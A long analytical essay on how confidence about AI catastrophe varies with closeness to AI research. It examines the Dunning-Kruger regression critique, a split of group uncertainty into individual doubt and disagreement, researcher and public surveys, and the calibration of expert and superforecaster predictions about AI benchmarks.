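Statisticians have argued for more than twenty years that chance alone can make the ignorant look overconfident. Suppose a hundred people know a subject equally well, and each correctly expects to get 7 out of 10 on a test. Some have bad luck and get 5, while others have good luck and get 9. If a researcher sorts them by score, those at the bottom seem to have overestimated themselves by 2 points and those at the top seem to have underestimated themselves by 2. This effect, called regression to the mean, appears because the researcher uses the same score, luck included, both to measure people's knowledge and to judge their predictions.

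People also tend to rate themselves above average. If everyone in the example predicts an 8 instead of a 7, the bottom group overestimates its score by 3 points and the top group underestimates its score by only 1. This looks just like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though everyone in the example is equally good at judging their own performance.

A post on a statistics blog, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), traces similar arguments to papers from 2002 and 2008. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that test scores have a minimum and a maximum, so someone who scores zero cannot underestimate their score.

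Researchers can partly solve the problem by measuring skill with one set of questions and people's errors about themselves with another. *Skill and self-knowledge* did this and still found that less skilled people overestimated themselves more, with correlations of −0.43 to −0.57. But differences in people's insight into their own performance contributed almost nothing to this pattern. It came from differences in performance, as it must if most people give similar estimates and some then do badly.

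The dispute continues. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, challenges a finding that people misjudge their intelligence by equal amounts whatever their level. A reply in The Psychologist to the critics cites evidence from outside ordinary tests, including a study in which the people worst at telling real news from fake were the most willing to spread fake news.

The objection applies less to the beginner's bubble than to the original effect. Regression to the mean would make overconfidence highest among the worst performers and steadily lower as scores improve, but in the bubble, overconfidence starts low, then rises and falls. Sanchez and Dunning also tracked people by how many cases they had seen rather than by score, so luck on a test couldn't decide who counted as a beginner. A general tendency to flatter oneself should have appeared from the first case, and it didn't.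 Their comparison of financial literacy at different ages also avoids sorting by score, though generations may differ for reasons unrelated to learning, such as whether they grew up with credit cards.

Lackner's main measure is harder to defend, because it uses the same answers to determine both knowledge and overconfidence. Light's team and Fonseca's grouped people by attitude, so a lucky test score could not put anyone in a particular group. A general tendency to overrate oneself also can't explain why people with strong attitudes rate themselves higher. But some people tend to choose the ends of a scale, which might explain the result because they would report both strong attitudes and great understanding. This is less of a problem for Light's bet than for a questionnaire, because exaggerating could cost participants money.

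### Skill with AI and certainty about its future

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* takes up these problems for people who use AI, raising the concern that AI assistance can weaken the link between how well people perform and how well they think they perform. A student who writes a good essay with a chatbot, for example, has to guess how much of the quality was their own. Someone can misjudge that badly and still have no firm opinion about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so researchers have to ask people about the risk itself to find out whether a little knowledge of AI makes them surer about it.

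Field's survey comes closer, since it asked machine-learning researchers about both safety concepts and danger, but it didn't measure how sure they were. A more direct study could randomly assign people who know little about AI to no teaching, one hour or fifty hours, then ask each person for a range for the chance of catastrophe. If a little knowledge makes people overconfident, the one-hour group should give the narrowest ranges. None of these people would have changed jobs, so distance from the laboratory couldn't explain the result.

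The subject taught would matter a lot, because someone can know one part of AI well and another barely at all. Even for basic science, Francisco and colleagues found that people who answered one question correctly were only slightly more likely to answer another correctly. A programmer may be an expert in getting useful code from a model, a beginner in how researchers test it for deception, and completely ignorant of how diseases spread. The learning account would then predict a different level of overconfidence in each part of the programmer's forecast of catastrophe.

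The kind of overconfidence a study measures also matters. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* distinguishes between people overestimating how well they did, thinking they are better than others, and being too certain that their beliefs are accurate. The zombie experiments compared people's confidence with their performance, and Light's participants bet on how much they knew. Confident claims about AI catastrophe fall under the third kind. A person can believe they know more about AI than most people and still say that the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

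The Behavioural Insights Team (2024) cites a review of several hundred studies of predictions and general knowledge, in which people were often about 15 percentage points too sure, for example 85 per cent confident and 70 per cent correct. But researchers could calculate that gap only because they eventually learned the correct answers. If a listener took 15 points off everyone's confidence about AI, a commentator who was 95 per cent sure of catastrophe and a columnist who was 95 per cent sure there would be none would both drop to 80 per cent, and the listener still wouldn't know which of them to believe.

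In the zombie experiments, participants' confidence stopped climbing when they met new cases that didn't fit their theories. The lack of an answer also means that people who think about AI risk don't get this correction. They can check narrower predictions, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but they can't watch a hundred civilizations build advanced AI and count how many survive. Somebody could therefore form a theory about the risk in a few weeks, work on the subject for twenty years and never meet a case that clearly contradicts it. If so, long experience might correct overconfidence much less in experts on AI risk, whether they are worried or not, than in doctors or pilots.

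## What surveys show about confidence in each group

Most surveys about AI risk ask each person for one probability and then report the group's median or average. If the median chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the respondents might all be unsure, or they might be quite sure but disagree with each other. The certainty trough is about how unsure each person is, so a test of it has to separate these two possibilities.

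### Individual uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose everyone in a group gives a probability *p* that an event will happen, and the average of their answers is *m*. A simple measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is the probability that it happens multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. Someone who answers 0 or 100 per cent scores zero, and someone who answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, the maximum. For the whole group, the measure splits exactly into two parts:

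*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side is the group's total uncertainty. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is individual uncertainty, or how unsure members are about the event. The variance is disagreement, or how far their answers spread around the average. The first equals *m* minus the average of *p*², and the second equals the average of *p*² minus *m*², so they add up to *m* − *m*², which is *m*(1 − *m*).

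For example, ten people might all put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, while in another group of ten, nine say 1 per cent and one says 91. Both groups average 10 per cent and have a total uncertainty of 0.09. In the first group, all of this is individual uncertainty. In the second, 0.0171 is individual uncertainty and 0.0729 is disagreement. A newspaper could report "10 per cent" for either group, although nearly everyone in the second has a firm opinion.

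If the trough applies to AI, individual uncertainty should be higher among the people who train and test models than among committed users and commentators. MacKenzie's curve doesn't directly predict how much people within a group disagree. If half of commentators were sure that AI would be catastrophic and the other half were sure that it wouldn't, they would disagree enormously but have very little individual uncertainty.

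The formula doesn't measure how good anyone's reasons are. One person might say 1 per cent after years of studying safeguards, and another because it is a natural figure to give for something that sounds unlikely, but both score 0.0099. The second person might give a very wide range if asked, or move to 5 per cent after a single conversation, so a proper test also has to ask for ranges or check how readily people revise their estimates.

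Groups with different averages are also hard to compare. Someone who estimates 40 per cent scores five times as high as someone who estimates 5 per cent, but may have thought about the question just as carefully and be just as unwilling to change their estimate.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

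*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 survey round. In answer to one version of a question, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean was much higher because some people gave very large numbers. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

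AI Impacts also asked participants how good or bad the future would be overall with high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It concluded that few participants were confident optimists or pessimists. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

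This is better evidence of individual uncertainty than the median, because it shows the same people taking both possibilities seriously. But their doubt could still be small. Someone who gives extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance scores 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum, and slightly more than half of the optimists gave less than 5 per cent. Whether such people count as confident depends on the threshold for confidence.

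AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2 per cent. Of these respondents, 51 per cent put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

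The two rounds did not necessarily have the same respondents, so the median could have risen because researchers changed their minds, new researchers entered the field or different people chose to reply. The rise therefore doesn't show how readily anyone revised an opinion.

### How much of the researchers' uncertainty is individual

The combined 2024 answers have a total uncertainty of about 0.149. The published shares aren't enough to calculate how much of this is individual uncertainty, but they do put limits on the amount.

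Disagreement would be smallest if the lower 49 per cent of respondents all answered just under 10 per cent, the upper 26 per cent all answered about 27 per cent, and the rest answered just under 25 per cent. Individual uncertainty would then be about 0.142, or 96 per cent of the total. Disagreement would be largest if the lower 49 per cent all answered zero, about 12 per cent of respondents answered 100 per cent, and the others answered 10 or 25 per cent. Individual uncertainty would then be about 0.048, or roughly a third of the total.

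Neither arrangement is realistic, so the true figure is probably well inside these limits. But the range still covers both a field of mostly unsure researchers and one where many are certain of opposite things. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate the exact split in a few minutes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) charts the spread of the 1,321 answers from 2023, so the data exist for at least that round.

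The same paper also shows why agreement can mislead. In it, 241 language models from 33 developers answered the extinction question, with a median of 10.0 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers resemble those of the invented group in which everyone says 10 per cent, and by the formula, nearly all of the total would be individual uncertainty.

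But the models did not reach 10 per cent independently. According to the paper, their answers probably reflect both their training data, including published polls of experts, and choices that developers made when aligning them. People who have all read the same survey could come to agree in a similar way. If most researchers in a laboratory give 10 per cent, some may have weighed the arguments while others have simply learned that 10 per cent is a respectable answer.

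The AI Impacts results also suggest that researchers aren't firmly committed to their estimates. In the 2024 round, they expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 and of the automation of all occupations by 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would presumably be able to do every job, so the definitions alone can't easily explain a 56-year gap. The AI Impacts team doesn't know why it is so large.

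A researcher with a settled view of when AI will replace human work should not give a date half a century different because the question is worded differently. However, the two questions may bring different obstacles to mind, such as laws that keep human doctors in their jobs. The discrepancy is also about dates, not the risk of catastrophe. Still, if wording changes estimated dates this much, a single probability of extinction probably makes people's opinions look more precise than they are.

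### Who answered, and who didn't

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to what she sees as misunderstandings that have led people to underestimate the survey's credibility.

Many people worry that frightened researchers are more likely to answer such surveys. The 2023 team compared participation across groups and found that most responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the groups the team could identify, but nobody can directly check the opinions of people who never answered. Only 10 per cent responded in 2024, so even a modest difference between those who replied and those who didn't could shift the median.

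Selection by confidence could matter as much for the certainty trough. Researchers who have no idea how likely extinction is may be the most inclined to ignore an invitation to estimate it, which would make the field look surer than it is. Or people who think the whole subject is nonsense may ignore the invitation, and the survey would miss some of the most confident sceptics.

According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it probably also under-represents researchers at frontier companies, who are closest to the newest models, because these companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. Most respondents produce knowledge about AI, but a specialist in medical imaging at a university may never have tested a frontier model for deception.

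### Surveys that measure other kinds of concern

In University College London's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question, which seems at first to contradict AI Impacts' findings. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK's summary of the survey, reports that 8.8 per cent named misinformation, 7.1 per cent the effect on jobs, and 5.4 per cent the public's misunderstanding of AI.

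The UCL figures show which dangers come to mind first but don't measure how probable researchers think each one is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may still name misinformation because it is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents had the same priorities. In 2024, 83 per cent of them thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

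Researchers can also be quite sure of themselves. One who answered the UCL survey worried that people don't recognize that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Someone with no doubts about the risk could have written this, or made the complaints about hype that Gallagher and his colleagues heard.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring individual uncertainty. It reports on a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, saw each other's reasoning and could then revise their ratings. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. With practical precautions in place, that number fell to five.

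These catastrophes are much less extreme than extinction. An event would count if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single very bad cyberattack might conceivably cause losses that large. The experts could therefore give catastrophes far higher probabilities than extinction without contradicting themselves.

The study's severity scale, which runs from negligible to catastrophic, is more useful here. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, reports that the experts spread their probabilities over both the middle of the scale and its catastrophic end. The article interprets this as doubt about how large the harm would be, not about whether there would be any. The spread shows that individual experts are uncertain only if it appears in each expert's own answers. An average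 could have the same spread if some experts were sure of moderate harm and others were sure of catastrophe.

The panel included people from academia, industry, government and civil society, so its answers could also be compared by distance from the research. Since the experts answered more than once, the study could show who revised their estimates and by how much. Someone who moves from 30 to 10 per cent after reading a few anonymous comments probably had little confidence in the first estimate. But people may also revise their answers to avoid standing out, even when they are anonymous.

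In a smaller, later poll, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3 per cent found this somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent not plausible at all.

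Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the 103 researchers surveyed put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or higher. That is not far from AI Impacts' 51 per cent, since random error alone could shift a result from a sample this small by about nine points. Of the same researchers, 22.3 per cent thought artificial general intelligence already existed, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible.

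The poll's verbal scales measure disagreement but show little about how certain respondents are. Someone who answers "very plausible" could put the risk at 15 per cent or at 80. Flat rejection is the answer that most clearly shows confidence, and few respondents chose it.

### Experts and the American public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic comparison by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Each expert had written a paper or given a presentation for at least one of 21 AI conferences. Pew recruited the adults by random sampling and weighted their answers to match the population, but the expert results represent only the experts who responded.

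The two groups disagreed most clearly about whether AI would be good for the country. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected it to have a positive effect over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. These figures measure optimism, not how certain people in either group were.

Pew's question about personal effects is a better measure of certainty because people could answer that they weren't sure. A third of the public gave that answer, while 43 per cent thought AI was more likely to harm them and 24 per cent thought it was more likely to benefit them. Among the experts, 76 per cent expected benefit and 15 per cent expected harm, so at most about 9 per cent were unsure.

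The experts were much surer than the public on this question, but many of them earn their living from AI, which gives them a simple reason to be sure. A researcher can be certain that AI will help their career while having no idea whether it will be safe in 2050. The answers are therefore only weak evidence against the view that people close to the research are full of doubt.

The public's uncertainty also depends on the question. When Pew asked about the future of particular occupations, 13 to 26 per cent of adults were unsure, depending on the job. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a later survey, from June 2025, in which 16 to 20 per cent were not sure how AI would affect people's abilities, such as thinking creatively and solving problems. Over half expected it to make people worse at thinking creatively. By then, 95 per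 cent of adults had heard at least a little about AI, which may have been enough for many to form an opinion.

A "not sure" answer is a rough measure of how uncertain a person is. It doesn't show whether someone has weighed both sides or never thought about the question, and people who choose an answer may be almost as unsure. As with missiles, doubts among the general public are not evidence for the far side of MacKenzie's curve.

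Pew also found that 60 per cent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. MacKenzie would probably expect users and people with a stake in a technology to trust it more, so this difference fits his account. But many of the company experts build AI, and the question didn't measure how sure either group was.

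The experts' sex made at least as much difference to their outlook. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. This could be partly because men and women work on different aspects of AI, since the conferences covered ethics and policy as well as technical research. Distance from the laboratory can explain the gap only if these differences in work account for most of it.

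### Members of the public who are nearly certain of doom

In mid-September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to pace AI development, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 20 per cent saw a significant risk of this, and 26 per cent a moderate one.

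At most about 14 per cent of the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 could have put the probability of doom at 90 per cent or higher. The mean answer was 18.2 per cent, with 51 per cent of respondents answering 10 per cent or more and 26 per cent answering 25 per cent or more. To reach that 14 per cent limit, nearly everyone else would have had to answer as low as those figures allow, including 49 per cent at exactly zero, so the real proportion must have been considerably smaller.

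This comparison fits Collins's view that confidence grows with distance, but the public and the researchers answered different questions almost two years apart. The researchers' question included permanent disempowerment, which should have raised their numbers. People took the Politico poll just after a week of headlines about AI killing everyone. Some may also have picked "almost certainly" from the short list of options to show that they were worried, and might have said 60 per cent if asked for a number.

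In the same poll, 22 per cent of respondents said they didn't know whether to pause AI development. The public can evidently include many people with no opinion and many with an extreme one, so an average level of public confidence would describe few people.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience at an event about AI risk at Harvard University, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5 per cent and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band, while the researchers' mean in 2023 was 16.2 per cent. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be interested in the danger already, and partly to changes in the question and two more years of AI progress.

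By the formula, this worried audience had more total uncertainty than the researchers, about 0.25 compared with 0.136. Much of it must have been individual uncertainty, because a person in the 40 to 60 per cent band scores at least 0.24. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50 per cent chance of losing everything is alarmed, but is also as unsure as possible about whether it will happen. The score does not measure how firmly that person would defend the 50 per cent estimate against argument.

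### Experts, superforecasters and the public on the same question

One advantage the Forecasting Research Institute has over Pew and AI Impacts is that it asks several groups to forecast the same measurable events. It launched a regular panel of experts in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the superforecasters who answer alongside the experts either finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a government-run forecasting tournament or did very well on a public forecasting site.

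In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the public when an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster saw an even chance of this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The groups almost agreed on how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, with medians of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public.

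The public expected slower progress than the experts, but that doesn't mean it was less confident. Two people can both give a milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and so both score 0.25 for that year, even if one is almost certain it will come between 2029 and 2031 and the other thinks it could take until 2060. Comparing the dates by which each thinks the chance is 10 or 90 per cent would reveal the difference.

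The institute also asked experts about broader scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reports that they gave, on average, a 23 per cent chance to rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. They gave an average chance of 28 per cent to slow progress, in which AI would be no more than a useful assistant. These percentages may be unreliable, because a commenter on that post argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question.

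Even if the percentages are right, they could mean either that most experts thought every scenario possible or that each was sure of a different one. The panel's report pools all the experts' forecasts into combined distributions. The width of a pooled distribution reflects disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty, just as *m*(1 − *m*) does.

### Laboratory staff and commentators

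None of these surveys uses a representative sample of people at frontier laboratories, who matter most for the left-hand side of the trough. Some of these people have shared their views publicly in interviews. The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and released 12 of them first, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

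Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him as calling that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

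These estimates are frightening, but none is a confident prediction. Irving's 50 per cent has the maximum uncertainty score, 0.25, and Williams's 70 per cent has a score of 0.21. Even if Nanda meant exactly 10 per cent, his score would be 0.09, higher than that of someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent and sounds far calmer. People who hear such statements as certainty of doom are probably reacting to how bad the outcome would be.

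Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent would have had less reason to agree to an interview. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

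Commentators are even harder to sample, because nobody keeps a list of them. The closest group with published estimates may be the volunteers in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, who forecast AI's progress in 2025. Of these forecasters, 73 per cent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80 per cent of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes.

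Epoch AI, a research organization, describes the forecasting contest's participants roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Many would fit the middle distance reasonably well, since they follow the models closely without necessarily building them. They were more worried than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, about half of whom gave 10 per cent or more. But "more than 10 per cent" could mean 11 or 99, so we can't tell from their answers whether they were also more certain. People who volunteer for a forecasting contest are probably also more comfortable with probabilities than the average columnist.

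One could study commentators' confidence through what they write. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) compared five ways of scoring how much certainty a scientific sentence expresses. One method counts hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", from a list of 540. To test the methods, the researchers labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand, and only 50 sounded certain. They then scored each paper by the least certain sentence in its abstract's conclusions.

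Applying the same method to newspaper columns and system cards would almost certainly show that the columns sound more certain, but this might reflect the genre rather than what the writers believe. Shao and Sourati found large differences in expressed certainty between scientific fields, years and countries. A better comparison would use one genre, such as opinion articles about AI risk by evaluators and by people who have never tested a model. Even then, editors might be more willing to publish the evaluators with the strongest opinions.

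### How well the answers fit the four views

The surveys differ a great deal in how much they reveal about certainty.

| Survey | Who answered | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Partly, because many people gave weight to both good and extremely bad outcomes | Yes, with answers from 0 to 100 per cent |
| AI Impacts, 2024, as told by Portfolio | 1,580 AI authors | Only within wide limits | Partly, from the shares above 10 and 25 per cent |
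| University College London, as told by Responsible AI UK | More than 4,000 AI researchers | No | Only about which concern comes first |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2025 | 272 experts from several sectors | Partly, from ratings of severity | Partly, from the experts' differing priorities |
| McClain and colleagues, 2024 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | Roughly, from "not sure" answers | Yes, about benefits and harms |
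| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | No, because the figures are medians | Between groups, but not within them |

AI researchers' survey answers give the trough some support. Few researchers were confident optimists or pessimists in 2023, and the share who thought doom nearly certain in 2024 must have been smaller than the 17 per cent of Americans who said so in Politico's poll. This roughly fits the idea that people who produce knowledge about AI have more doubts than people who get it second-hand. But the general public isn't MacKenzie's middle group, so the comparison is weak evidence about the bottom of the trough.

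Other groups that seem closer to the middle distance don't obviously fit. The Harvard audience was more uncertain than AI researchers by the formula, because so many of its members gave estimates near 50 per cent. A supporter of the trough could reply that these people may have held their estimates very firmly, or that an audience at a public lecture hasn't committed itself to anything. Both replies are reasonable, but they show how easily a supporter could explain away an unfavourable result.

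The view that producers are the most certain fits the evidence on personal benefit better than the evidence on catastrophe. Pew found that few experts were unsure whether AI would benefit them personally, which is probably the question on which they had the most private information. But the laboratory staff who have estimated the chance of catastrophe gave figures of 10, 50 and 70 per cent, all of which leave a lot of room for doubt. A handful of interviews can't establish what is typical, though, and confident colleagues may have had no reason to speak up.

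Disagreement among people with similar jobs is the best evidence for the camp view. AI researchers' estimates in 2023 covered the whole scale, which would be unlikely if distance from the research were the main influence on them. Field's survey also supports this view, since academics and industry staff answered alike while a few safety researchers differed sharply. But researchers could disagree without belonging to camps, either because they know different parts of the subject or because some took "disempowerment" to include a future in which people willingly hand most decisions to AI.

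The surveys provide the least evidence on whether a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Epoch AI's forecasters were mostly early in their careers and more worried than established researchers, and the Americans who are nearly certain of doom have presumably heard something about AI. But neither group took a knowledge test or gave ranges for their estimates. A worried newcomer who says 30 per cent is more uncertain by the formula than a professor who says 2 per cent, so the newcomer's higher number can't count as overconfidence.

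AI Impacts could probably collect the missing ranges more cheaply than anyone else, since it already surveys well over a thousand researchers. It could also ask those researchers whether they have personally tested a frontier model, and put the same questions to technology journalists and investors. People inside the laboratories would still be the hardest to reach, because their employers might not want them to answer.

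## Whether people closer to the research forecast it better

MacKenzie's curve shows how sure different groups are about a technology, but it doesn't measure whether they are right. The planners in his account trusted the missiles' accuracy figures more than the engineers did, but the missiles were never used in a nuclear war, so nobody learned which group had judged them better. Beliefs about AI are easier to check because people have made many forecasts with specific dates, and some of those dates have passed.

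### How doubt can be wrong

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. Estimates can be too high or too low. In the invented missile example, the engineer gave a 60 per cent chance that a missile would land as close to its target as its makers claimed, the planner gave 95 per cent, and the supporter of bombers gave 5 per cent. Suppose they gave the same estimates for each of a hundred missiles, and 90 landed that close. The planner's estimate would be 5 points too high and the engineer's 30 points too low.

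Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score. They count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the stated probability, square the difference and average the results, so lower scores are better. The planner scores 0.09, the engineer 0.18 and the supporter of bombers 0.81. If only 70 missiles had landed as promised, the engineer would have scored 0.22 and the planner 0.27. The engineer scores better than the planner only if fewer than 78 land as promised.

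Engineers who watch tests go wrong have a reason to doubt, but they can't tell from that alone how much to doubt. They may give failures too much weight, or may have stopped noticing them, as Lahsen thought some climate modellers had. The planner could be right through luck or because the engineers did good work. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is necessary to find out whose confidence matches their accuracy.

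### Specialists and superforecasters on AI benchmarks

The largest such comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, those that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three of these concerned its scores on benchmarks, and the fourth concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

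| What AI achieved | Probability that domain experts had given it | Probability that superforecasters had given it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

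Neither group expected the four results, but the experts gave them about two and a half times as much probability on average. This seems to be evidence that people closer to the research forecast it better, but the results are closer to one surprise than to four, because language models improving faster than people expected lay behind all of them.

The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts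 did better because their field happened to move fast.

Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own domain and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly at the third percentile, so some combination of knowledge and forecasting skill clearly helped. But individual participants failed to beat two formulas that use no subject knowledge, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

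The groups have ranked differently in other contests. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and they guessed too low. They guessed too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did. According to the same review, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay.

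The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same error. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That score meant solving 5 of 15 problems. According to a note under the post, earlier models had already solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts' forecast was too low, but the five-year error may overstate how much they misjudged the technology.

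The panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model managed 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, which produces the measurements, added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. With almost eight months of the year left, this result already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have answered after seeing the new result.

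Superforecasters seem to have learned from their forecasting errors. The institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's average moved by only 0.07. Willingness to revise is a good sign in a forecaster, but nobody can yet say whether the revised figures are more accurate.

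None of these results separates out the staff of frontier laboratories. The experts are specialists of various kinds, so comparing them with superforecasters tests whether subject knowledge helps more than forecasting skill, but hardly tests whether people who train models forecast better than people who read about them.

### How often wide ranges held the answer

Ranges are better than single numbers for studying confidence, because overconfident people will give ranges that are too narrow. The volunteers who forecast AI's progress during 2025 could add an 80 per cent range to each answer, which is a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the true answer. Between 111 and 149 of the 421 volunteers gave a usable range, depending on the question.

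Epoch AI's figures imply that about 81 per cent of the ranges for the five AI benchmarks contained the result, which is almost exactly right, so the volunteers judged their own uncertainty about benchmark scores well. This counts against the assumption that people at the middle distance, where many of these volunteers seem to belong, are overconfident.

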